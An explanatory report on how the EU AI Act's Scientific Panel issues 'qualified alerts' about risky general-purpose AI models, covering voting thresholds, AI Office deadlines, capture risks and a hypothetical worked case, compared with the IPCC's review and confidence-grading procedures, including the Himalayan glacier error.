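# Scientific alerts on AI risk: the EU AI Act's Scientific Panel and the IPCC precedent

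## The AI Act's Scientific Panel, the IPCC and the problem of capture

The Scientific Panel is a body of up to 60 independent experts that advises the European Commission on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Article 68 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act provides for the panel, and the Commission appointed its first members on 1 June 2026. The panel's work is mostly advisory, but it also has a power that few scientific advisers hold. If its members suspect that a particular model endangers the Union, they can send the Commission a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", without being asked.

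That power is of little use unless warnings arrive in time to act on them and the people who write them are independent of anyone who would prefer a different answer or silence. An obvious precedent for scientific advice on a contested risk is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. It has decades of experience in keeping science credible under political pressure, but it was not designed to be quick.

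### Which models the rules cover

The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the Act's definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. A provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, free or for payment. American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU are also providers.

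The definition leaves out models that their makers use for research, development or prototyping before release. Read literally, it puts a laboratory's unreleased models outside the panel's remit, which is awkward for a body meant to give early warning.

Under the Act, providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. They must assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A systemic risk is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced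 models have shown, so the threshold rises as models improve. A model at the frontier in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026, even though it could still do as much harm.

Capability is hard to measure, so the lawmakers added a proxy. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The count includes computation used for pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The recital describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

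Proxies such as the AI Act's regulatory threshold become outdated. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it although experts and EU governments had urged an update. The amendments of July 2026 left it unchanged. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028.

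Having too many models above the training-compute threshold is a nuisance for regulators, but for a warning body, missing a dangerous model below it is worse. Better training methods make this more likely because developers get more capability out of each operation. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the panel. The panel's job is partly to identify dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

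### The AI Office, the AI Board and the panel

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. In law, a reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission, not to a separate agency. The officials who receive the panel's alerts therefore work for the institution that runs much of Europe's industrial and trade policy.

National governments have their own body, the AI Board, with one representative per member state. It advises the Commission and the member states on how to apply the Act, and it can give the Commission an opinion on a qualified alert. The AI Office attends its meetings without a vote and provides its secretariat. Companies are represented on a separate Advisory Forum, alongside civil society and academia.

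The Scientific Panel exists, in the words of the European Commission's *Recital 151*, to support "in particular the monitoring activities of the AI Office". *Article 68*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists its tasks:

- alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks at Union level;
- help to develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating what models can do;
- advise on the classification of models and systems, including which models carry systemic risk;
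- contribute to tools and templates;
- support national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that police products, when they ask for help, and assist them in cross-border cases;
- support the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure, which deals with disputes over one country's measures against an AI system.

Individual members may also evaluate models on the Commission's behalf (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). These tasks are a lot of work for people with other jobs, and only the first one listed involves issuing warnings.

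The Commission adopted the detailed rules for the panel in March 2025, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). It took applications from June to September and announced the 60 members in June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Article 68 had applied since 2 August 2025, so for ten months the law provided for a warning body that had no members. The delay mattered less than it might have, because the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

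Members of the Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. According to the European Commission, most work in academia and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations with links to the public sector. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

### What a qualified alert is

*Article 90*, in the European Commission's online text, allows the panel to issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Article 51 conditions for systemic risk. The alert must identify the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It can include information the panel's members gathered themselves. A majority of the panel must back the alert, and the AI Office then decides whether to use its powers.

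The word "qualified" in "qualified alert" has a sense closer to that in "qualified majority", which means a majority that meets set conditions. It does not mean that the alert comes with reservations, as an auditor's qualified opinion does. Other language versions of the implementing regulation support this reading. For alerts under Article 90, the German version uses "qualifizierte Warnungen" (European Commission, 2025), and the Commission's Romanian version uses "alerte calificate". Neither adjective has the English sense of hedging.

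The alert is formal, but its substance can be quite tentative, because the panel needs only "reason to suspect", not proof. The words "concrete identifiable" make the test stricter. In its call for candidates, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the Commission said that the panel would alert the AI Office to "emerging risks", which sounds broader than Article 90. Because an alert concerns a particular model, it is not obvious that the members could issue one if they came to think that AI models in general were getting harder to monitor, though they could still raise this with the AI Office as ordinary advice.

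### The IPCC

The IPCC is a United Nations body whose members are governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created it. Thousands of scientists write and review its reports without pay from the IPCC, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies. One working group covers the physical science of climate change, another its impacts and how societies can adapt, and a third how to limit it. Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected Bureau chooses among them. Member governments also set the budget and provide part of the money.

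The IPCC assesses existing research and does none of its own. After several rounds of review, governments agree the wording of each report's summary line by line. Between 1990 and 2023, the IPCC completed six full assessments, at intervals of five to seven years, and 14 special reports on particular topics. A seventh cycle began in July 2023. The reports describe what scientists know and how confident they are in it. They are not alerts, and the IPCC has no procedure by which its authors could vote to tell a regulator that one company's plant is dangerous. Even its Technical Papers, which follow a simplified procedure, are based on material already in its other reports.

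### Capture, and where it could come from

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of capture. It treats regulation as something an industry acquires, like its other inputs. The state can grant subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Firms that want these things offer votes and money in return. They tend to win because each firm has a lot at stake, while the cost to any one member of the public is too small to be worth fighting over.

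Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars had become too quick to diagnose capture. By their definition, capture happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should be able to say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry plausibly caused the move. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should.

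That standard is demanding, and it is even harder to meet for a panel that issues warnings. When the panel is silent, outsiders cannot tell whether the models are safe, the evidence is missing or somebody has pressured the members.

Both texts are mainly about industry, but a scientific body can also lose its independence to others. This section therefore defines capture more broadly, as steering a public body's judgements towards the interests of those it judges, those who run it or a group within it. Four parties could capture the Scientific Panel in this way.

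An AI provider would usually rather not be the subject of an alert. It can offer experts research funding, access to models or a future job, and it holds most of the evidence. The Commission's rules bar panel members, during their term, from working for a provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Capture by industry could produce bad alerts as well as prevent needed ones. Stigler's point about competitors suggests that a large firm that already carries the systemic-risk duties might welcome an alert about a smaller rival.

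**The Commission** selects the members, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, helps to run the secretariat and can dismiss an expert who breaks the independence rules. It also pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the rules provide no such pay for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The Commission could influence the panel without acting in bad faith, since one of the Act's aims is to promote AI uptake and a busy official has reasons to prefer advisers who answer the questions put to them. However, Article 68 forbids members to seek or take instructions from anyone, and they can start work on an alert whenever they like.

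A member state with a prominent AI company may not want that company investigated, but its government has little formal control over the panel. The Commission has to appoint between one and three nationals of each country, if suitable candidates apply, but these experts do not represent their governments. The AI Board can give an opinion on an alert but cannot veto it. A government would therefore be more likely to put pressure on the Commission than on the experts.

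**The scientists themselves.** People who trained in the same few places and read the same papers can share a blind spot even if nobody has paid them to. They may overrate the dangers they study, or dismiss ones that their methods do not pick up. This would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, since no industry need intend it, though a chapter by James Kwak in their volume describes a related problem, in which regulators absorb the outlook of the people they deal with. Shared blind spots belong on the list because they can distort a warning just as badly, and because the usual safeguard does little about them, since a declaration of interests records contracts and shareholdings but not assumptions.

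On paper, then, the Scientific Panel is best protected against the companies and least protected against its own members' habits of thought. The IPCC is exposed to influence from governments, which belong to it by design, but companies have less control over its evidence, most of which anyone can read. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy only in 2011, after an outside review, whereas the Scientific Panel had such rules before it had members.

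| | Scientific Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Advise on general-purpose AI models and warn of systemic risks | Assess knowledge of climate change, its impacts and possible responses |
| **Members** | Up to 60 experts in a personal capacity, appointed by the Commission | Governments; unpaid scientists write the reports |
| **Evidence** | Public sources, the panel's own findings, and company documents if the Commission agrees to request them | Existing research and other literature; no research of its own |
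| **Government role** | The AI Board may give an opinion on an alert but does not approve it | Governments commission reports, nominate authors and approve summaries line by line |
| **Timing** | An alert at any time | A full assessment every five to seven years, with special reports in between |
| **Legal effect** | The AI Office must evaluate an alert, and may then investigate | None directly; reports inform policy |

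## How a qualified alert is issued and what the Commission must do with it

To issue a qualified alert, members of the panel need a suspicion that fits one of two legal grounds and the support of more than half of the panel. The AI Office must then evaluate every alert and decide within two weeks whether to use its powers over the model's provider. It does not have to use them.

### A concrete risk, or a model in the wrong class

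Article 90, in the European Commission's online text, provides for two kinds of alert. A risk alert concerns a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", while a classification alert concerns a model that seems to meet the Article 51 conditions for systemic risk, whether or not anyone can yet say what harm it would do.

For a risk alert, members must be able to name a concrete danger, for example if they suspect that a certain model can break into the control systems of water utilities in several countries. A general sense that models of its size are dangerous is not enough. Article 90 sets no number of countries for "Union level", so it is unclear whether a threat to a single country's hospitals would qualify.

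A classification alert can be based on evidence such as an estimate of training compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run. The European Commission lists compute measurement among the panel's fields of expertise. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that its model will pass it. If a provider does not do so, the panel can still alert the Commission. According to *Recital 113*, on Mishcon de Reya's site, alerts should make the AI Office aware of models that may need the systemic-risk label.

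The European Commission expects providers to notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which may be well before release. A classification alert might also come that early, while a model is still in training, though outsiders would rarely know enough to write one.

The classification ground is untidily drafted. A model can meet the Article 51 conditions if the Commission has decided that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this would require the panel to suspect that the Commission had already made the decision the alert is meant to prompt. *Recital 163*, also in the European Commission's text, supports a more sensible reading, in which the panel need only suspect that the model meets criteria "that would lead to a classification". The criteria for a Commission decision are in Annex XIII and include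 the number of parameters, dataset size and number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Article 52 allows the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk after a qualified alert, but it cites only risk alerts and omits the alerts designed for classification. Article 92, on model evaluations, has the same cross-reference. The omission looks like a drafting mistake and probably does little harm, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, whatever prompted it to look. Still, panel members who have evidence for both grounds would be wise to cite both.

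### How much suspicion is enough

The panel needs only "reason to suspect" to issue a qualified alert, which is a low bar compared with others in the amended Act. A national authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" a breach to ask the AI Office to look into certain AI systems. The Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

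There is a good argument for this. The company that built a model usually has the best evidence about it, and the panel has no power of its own to demand that evidence. If members had to prove a risk before raising it, a provider could avoid alerts by publishing less. A false alarm also does fairly little harm, since an alert alone does not impose a fine or take a model off the market.

The argument against a low threshold is that even a weak suspicion can hurt a company if it leaks, and that officials who receive several poor alerts will read the next one less carefully. The words "concrete identifiable" give some protection, because members must specify what they suspect a model can do, even if they are unsure that it can. The Act sets no minimum probability. A one-in-five chance that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen would, on most readings, be reason enough to suspect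 a risk.

The alert must be "duly reasoned" and include the facts, the panel's reasons and the provider's point of contact, but little else is compulsory. The panel does not have to estimate how likely the harm is, propose a remedy or ask the provider for its account. Requiring a point of contact could cause trouble, because an anonymous group that releases a model for anyone to download may not have an obvious one, and an alert with a missing item is arguably incomplete.

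### From a suspicion to 31 votes

Article 7(2) of the European Commission's implementing regulation lets panel members start an alert on their own initiative. It sets no minimum number of members, so one expert can presumably start the process alone. The Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for a task, but members do not have to wait for those appointments. They can use public evidence and their own tests, and they can ask the Commission to obtain documents from the provider.

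Three or more members can also request a thematic hearing with outside parties, which the chair may then ask the secretariat to organise. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. A hearing may be the best way for a minority that cannot win a vote to make a concern public, but the publicity is a drawback for members who are quietly building a case against one provider.

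Article 18 requires "at least a simple majority of the members" to issue the alert. The majority is based on the whole membership, not just the members who vote, so 31 of the panel's 60 members must vote in favour. A member who is absent, abstains or is recused because of a conflict of interest therefore has the same effect as one who votes against.

| Members who vote | Votes needed in favour | Share of those voting |
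|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31 | 52% |
| 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 40 | 31 | 78% |
| 35 | 31 | 89% |
| 31 | 31 | 100% |
| 30 or fewer | 31 | Cannot pass |

Low turnout makes the panel more cautious than its members are. If all 60 members were ranked from most to least easily convinced by the evidence, the outcome of a full vote would depend on the 31st. If 20 members drawn evenly from across the ranking did not vote, it would depend on someone around 46th, who would be much more sceptical. A vacant seat, unlike a member who does not vote, can lower the number of votes needed. If one person resigned and the Commission had not yet found a replacement, the panel would have 59 members and need 30 votes rather than 31.

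Absences are likely because the panel's members have other jobs. Their expertise ranges from cyberattacks to the measurement of compute, so an alert about a cyber capability would need votes from many members who do not work on cybersecurity. A conscientious expert might abstain on a subject outside their field, and under this rule an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

The Commission explains in the regulation's recitals that it chose the majority rule because an alert can have serious implications for a provider. That is fair, but requiring a majority of those voting, with a minimum turnout, would also have protected providers without treating every absence as an objection.

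The panel's rules of procedure could ease the problem. Article 8 requires them to cover voting, "including through silence procedure". In EU practice, this usually means that a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline, so people who do not reply count as agreeing. That would reverse the effect of not replying, but perhaps not for alerts. Article 18 allows the panel to add "more specific procedures", which suggests that it can fill in detail but not replace the majority requirement. And if a single objection is enough to stop the silence procedure, the panel could use it to approve minutes but not to issue a disputed warning about a large company.

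The Commission must publish the panel's rules of procedure. Its page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, includes the members' declarations but no rules, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, about the meeting of 23 November, doesn't mention a vote on any. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Advisory Forum adopted its own rules of procedure on 16 November and that the AI Board endorsed new ones two days later. Until the panel's rules appear, it is safest to assume that an alert needs the approval of 31 members.

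The panel also cannot write these rules alone. It adopts them by simple majority, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. The AI Office, which will receive the alerts, provides the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, so it helps decide how hard alerts are to issue.

### Two weeks from a complete alert

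The panel sends an alert through a secure interface that the AI Office must provide. The interface must also allow for correcting, modifying, withdrawing and closing alerts. It is unclear whether withdrawing an alert takes another majority vote. This matters because anyone who wanted to stop an alert after the vote would try to have it withdrawn. The panel could settle this in its rules of procedure.

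Under Article 19, the AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it. At any time before its decision, the Office may require more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. The natural reading is that the full two weeks then start again, so an official who sends a question on day 13 would have another two weeks after receiving the answer. The regulation does not limit the number of questions or set a penalty for missing the deadline, such as treating the alert as accepted.

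Article 19 does not make clear who should answer. It refers to "the requesting member of the scientific panel", but an alert comes from a majority of the panel and has no requesting member. The same phrase makes sense in the article on requests for company documents, and the Commission may have copied it from there. If the answer changes the substance of the alert, someone will also have to decide whether the panel must vote again.

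All of this could happen without bad faith. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin. If the same unit handles alerts, a difficult one would go to people who already have dozens of models to watch, and requesting more information would be an easy way to gain time.

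### What can follow

Recital 163 describes alerts as prompting "follow-ups, such as investigations", but the binding text is weaker. Under Article 90, once the Commission has informed the AI Board, it "may" use its powers. It must evaluate the alert and decide whether to use them. If it decides to use none of its powers under Articles 91 to 93, it must close the alert.

The mildest of these powers is to request documents or information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text, requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose and to set a deadline. Before sending a formal request, the AI Office can talk to the provider in a "structured dialogue". The Commission does not need an alert to use this power, and it announced none before it put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026.

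*Article 92*, in the European Commission's online text, allows the AI Office to go further and evaluate a model, after consulting the Board, either because documents were not enough to establish whether the provider complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint panel members to do the testing. Evaluations of systemic risk cover only models "with systemic risk", so if a model below the compute threshold turned out to be dangerous, the Commission might have to designate it first or else evaluate it for compliance.

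Designation under Article 52 brings the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. The provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. Designation is not on the list of measures that keep an alert open. On a literal reading, the AI Office would therefore have to close an alert if its only response was to have the model designated, so a closed alert has not necessarily been rejected.

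*Article 93* (European Commission online text) contains the strongest powers. The Commission can request that a provider comply with its basic duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme case. Yet Article 93 explicitly requires evidence only for a mitigation request, which must follow an evaluation. The only condition for a recall is that it be "necessary and appropriate". In an emergency, this would let the Commission restrict a model on the market after an alert without weeks of testing, though a company would surely challenge a recall based on suspicion alone.

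A provider can also avoid these measures by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make the commitments binding and declare the matter finished. This is often the fastest way to fix the problem, but it depends on officials being able to judge whether the commitments would work. The panel remains involved, because whenever the AI Office launches measures after an alert, the secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on them.

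A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that fails to answer a formal information request or answers it misleadingly.

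The July 2026 amendments in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) did not change the articles on classification, alerts, evaluations, measures and fines for general-purpose models. They added a requirement for the AI Office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the requirement does not guarantee funding.

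It also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. These include entering business premises in the Union and examining records. An alert about a model could therefore lead indirectly to an inspection of the product built on it, if the AI Office had reasonable grounds to suspect that the product broke the Act's rules.

### Closing an alert without giving reasons

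Article 19 does not require the AI Office to tell the panel why it has closed an alert, even though this is the one procedure in which the panel's 31 experts have formally warned of a danger. The Commission must have considered requiring reasons when it wrote the regulation, because the AI Office has to state them when it refuses a national authority's request for help from the panel or refuses to ask a company for documents on the panel's behalf.

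Under the 2026 amendments, when a national authority asks the AI Office to look into an AI system that the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to reply, but it must either say that it intends to act or explain why not. The panel gets a faster reply, but that reply may include neither a stated intention to act nor an explanation.

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights places a general duty on public authorities to give reasons for their decisions. A conscientious official might well apply this duty to alerts, but the panel probably could not enforce it, since the panel is an advisory body and closing an alert does not obviously affect anyone's legal rights. If the AI Office closes an alert without giving reasons, panel members cannot tell whether it found the evidence weak, thought the risk tolerable or had no time to look.

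National governments may not hear of the closure either. The AI Office must inform the AI Board before it uses its powers and must report the measures it takes, but it has no such duty when it decides to take no measures. The Board has a right to give an opinion on an alert, but it cannot use that right if it does not know the alert exists. By contrast, the AI Office must report regularly to the Board on the panel's requests for company documents and its decisions on them.

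### Whether anyone else finds out

The public may not hear of an alert. Article 12 of the implementing regulation lists what the secretariat must publish, including the panel's "opinions or recommendations" in fulfilment of its Article 68 tasks, but does not mention alerts.

It arguably covers them anyway, since alerting the AI Office is one of the Article 68 tasks and a reasoned warning is surely an opinion. But the regulation's provision on hearings refers to tasks under Article 68 "and 90", which suggests that alerts are separate. Even if it does cover them, the secretariat can withhold anything that would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union", a term that can be read broadly.

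The Commission sometimes has good reason to delay publishing an alert or to redact its contents. An alert might describe how to make a model attack a hospital, and publishing it before the provider has fixed the problem would help attackers. A company could also lose customers over a suspicion that turned out to be wrong. These risks are much weaker reasons to hide how many alerts the panel has sent and what happened to them. The Commission could publish a log of dates and outcomes without naming any model, and this would reveal very little.

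If an alert leads the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, the model should appear on the list of such models that the Commission must publish. For now, a closed alert would leave no public trace. The Commission's report on the panel's November 2026 meeting mentions no alert. There probably had not been one, but the Commission has no clear duty to publish alerts, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence.

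### An alert from start to finish

Suppose that on Monday 11 January 2027 a company starts offering a new model in the EU through its online service. Training took 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, so the company has not notified anyone. The week allowed for voting and the provider's deadline for replying are also invented.

- **18 January:** Three panel members test the model and find that it can break into a type of controller that water utilities use in nine member states. It succeeded in two attempts out of five, on copies in a laboratory. They decide to prepare an alert.
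- **1 February:** They circulate a draft that cites both the concrete risk and the case for classification.
- **8 February:** Voting closes with 33 in favour, 6 against and 21 not voting. The alert passes with two votes to spare. If three of its supporters had been travelling, it would have failed by 30 votes to 6.
- **9 February:** The panel sends the alert. If it is complete, the AI Office has until 23 February.
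- **22 February:** The AI Office asks for the full test logs, and the alert becomes incomplete.
- **1 March:** The members supply the logs. The new deadline is 15 March.
- **15 March:** The AI Office informs the Board, and the Commission sends the company a request for information, to answer within three weeks.
- **5 April:** The company replies. Its own tests found the same weakness.
- **26 April:** The Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. The AI Office can now consult the Board and evaluate it on that basis. The company cannot ask for a reassessment before 26 October.

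Eight weeks pass between the first suspicion and the first formal measure, although everyone has behaved reasonably. The AI Office said "two weeks" but took almost five. By the time of the designation, the model has been on the market for 15 weeks without restriction. The Commission could have moved faster by going straight to Article 93 in March, if it had been willing to defend a restriction based on laboratory tests by three people.

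Suppose instead that the AI Office closes the alert on 15 March. It does not have to give the panel a reason or tell the Board, and it would not inform the water utilities. No rule prevents the members from issuing a second alert about the same model with more evidence, but they would have to guess what was wrong with the first and get 31 votes again.

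## How IPCC scientists assess, review and grade evidence

A qualified alert must give reasons, but the AI Act sets no method for weighing evidence or for expressing how sure the panel's members are. The IPCC has detailed rules for both, some of which it rewrote after an embarrassing mistake about Himalayan glaciers. The full IPCC process takes years and involves hundreds of people, but a panel of 60 could use several parts of it even when time is short.

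### From outline to final draft

An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), member governments then decide whether to go ahead, and they agree the scope, schedule and budget. *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, pointed out that settling the outline this early makes it hard to add new findings. Governments also ask about topics on which little research exists.

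The bureau of each working group chooses authors from the nominees and can add experts it knows from their publications. Coordinating lead authors run a chapter, lead authors write it, and contributing authors supply text or data on particular points. The bureau should aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and at least one author from a developing country. In 2010, few of the people who wrote to the InterAcademy Council knew why the IPCC had picked some scientists and not others.

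The authors write a first draft from the published research, including competing views that have significant support. Experts then review it. The IPCC (2011) agreed to let experts sign up as reviewers themselves, whereas under the earlier rules governments nominated them. The IPCC (2026) opened registration for experts worldwide to review the first draft of its next report on physical science between 10 August and 2 October.

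After revisions, a second draft goes to both experts and governments, along with a draft of the Summary for Policymakers. Each government sends a single set of comments. The authors then write the final draft, and governments comment once more on the summary before they meet to approve it line by line.

Two to four review editors oversee the review of each chapter but do not write or review it themselves. They advise the authors on contentious points, check that every substantive comment gets proper consideration and make sure that genuine disputes appear in the text. They must also report in writing to the governments. Their power is limited because the lead authors have the final say on the text. They are not fully independent, since the co-chairs responsible for the report take part in selecting them, and one of a chapter's editors is normally a member of the working group's bureau.

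Drafts are confidential until governments accept the report. The IPCC then publishes the drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies on its website, so anyone can check how the authors handled an objection.

The IPCC lists 234 authors, 36 of them review editors, from 64 countries for the physical science volume of its Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021. Chavelli's *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6* counted 13,487 different works in the volume's references. According to the IPCC, 1,891 experts and 47 governments took part in the review. They sent 23,462 comments on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 in a last round. The total of 78,007 is nearly 400 comments for each of the 198 people who wrote the chapters.

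### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors have to use fixed terms to state how certain each key finding is. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current terms.

IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent, high-quality studies or methods give consistent results. Authors also rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to judge their confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high.

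Confidence increases with more evidence and more agreement, but no formula determines the level, and two teams could reasonably assign different levels to the same combination. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report both and assign no confidence level. They should present findings of low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why they include them.

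The confidence scale used to have numbers, which the InterAcademy Council reproduces from the guidance for the 2007 report:

| Confidence | Chance of being correct (2007 report) |
|---|---|
| Very high | At least 9 in 10 |
| High | About 8 in 10 |
| Medium | About 5 in 10 |
| Low | About 2 in 10 |
| Very low | Less than 1 in 10 |

The 2010 guidance dropped them, and authors should no longer treat confidence as a probability. For probabilities they have a separate likelihood scale:

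| Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use finer terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% probability is "likely" as well as "very likely". A likelihood term implies high or very high confidence in the estimate behind it.

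Scientists need a confidence scale as well as a likelihood scale because a probability alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Somebody could put the chance that a new AI model will help criminals at 50% after months of testing, or after reading one press release, and an official would want to know which. Confidence can be left out when everyone understands the odds. The InterAcademy Council gave the example of having very high confidence that a throw of two dice is extremely unlikely to produce a double six. The chance is 1 in 36, or about 3%, and mentioning confidence adds nothing because everyone understands dice.

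The Council had a better objection to how authors used the old confidence scale. The 2007 report gave "very high confidence" to a statement that climate change would harm nearly all European regions in some way, which is so vague that it could hardly be wrong. Despite little evidence, it also gave "high confidence" to a claim that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to half by 2020. The Council recommended giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes backed by enough evidence.

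The new guidance has not ended the confusion. According to *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later special reports, critics thought scientists applied the guidance inconsistently in the next full assessment, but the IPCC has not changed it since 2010.

Two other parts of the guidance are less well known and may be more useful to the Scientific Panel. Authors must write a "traceable account" of how they got from the evidence to the grade. Because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down a private judgement before discussion starts.

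### Unreviewed sources and the glacier error

The IPCC's rule on sources is in Annex 2 of Appendix A to the principles that govern its work. Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed research, but they can use reports from governments, companies and research institutions if they check the quality themselves. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. Blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications of results are unacceptable.

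If a source is not publicly available, the authors must send a copy to the working group's support staff. Reviewers can ask to see it, and the secretariat keeps it after publication in case someone later alleges an error.

The IPCC would have lost much of its evidence if it had banned all sources without peer review, though a ban would have been simpler. In the Third Assessment Report of 2001, journal articles made up 84% of the references on physical science, 59% of those on impacts and only 36% of those on limiting climate change, according to figures that the InterAcademy Council cites.

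The process can go wrong, as it did in the chapter on Asia in the 2007 report on impacts. One paragraph put the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 at "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The next sentence contradicted this, projecting that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. In January 2010, *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim* (Vaughan, 2010) reported that *New Scientist* had traced the claim to a 1999 interview with a scientist.

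The IPCC (2010) soon admitted that the paragraph contained "poorly substantiated estimates" and that the drafters had not properly applied IPCC standards of evidence. It stood by its broader conclusion that glaciers would lose mass faster during the century. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) noted that the admission did not quote the faulty claim.

In March 2010, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's 12-member committee examined the published review comments, including 1,553 on the chapter on Asia. Six experts had reviewed the first draft of that chapter's glacier section without criticising it, but two reviewers of the second draft had found problems.

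One of them, David Saltz, noticed the contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors' note on his comment reads "Missed to clarify this one". The other, Hayley Fowler, cited research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors replied that they could not get the papers and would consider them for the final version. The paragraph stayed in, and the review editors did not make the authors deal with either comment.

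In this case at least, the IPCC needed somebody to insist on an answer, not more reviewers. The InterAcademy Council judged the IPCC successful overall but wanted review editors to use their full authority. It also proposed that the editors list the most serious objections after each review, so that authors could answer those in detail and spend less time on the rest.

The IPCC adopted new guidance for review editors and raised the maximum number per chapter to four. It also clarified which sources are unacceptable. The Council had wanted reports to flag sources that had not been peer-reviewed, but the IPCC's 2013 procedures put all sources in the reference list without requiring a flag.

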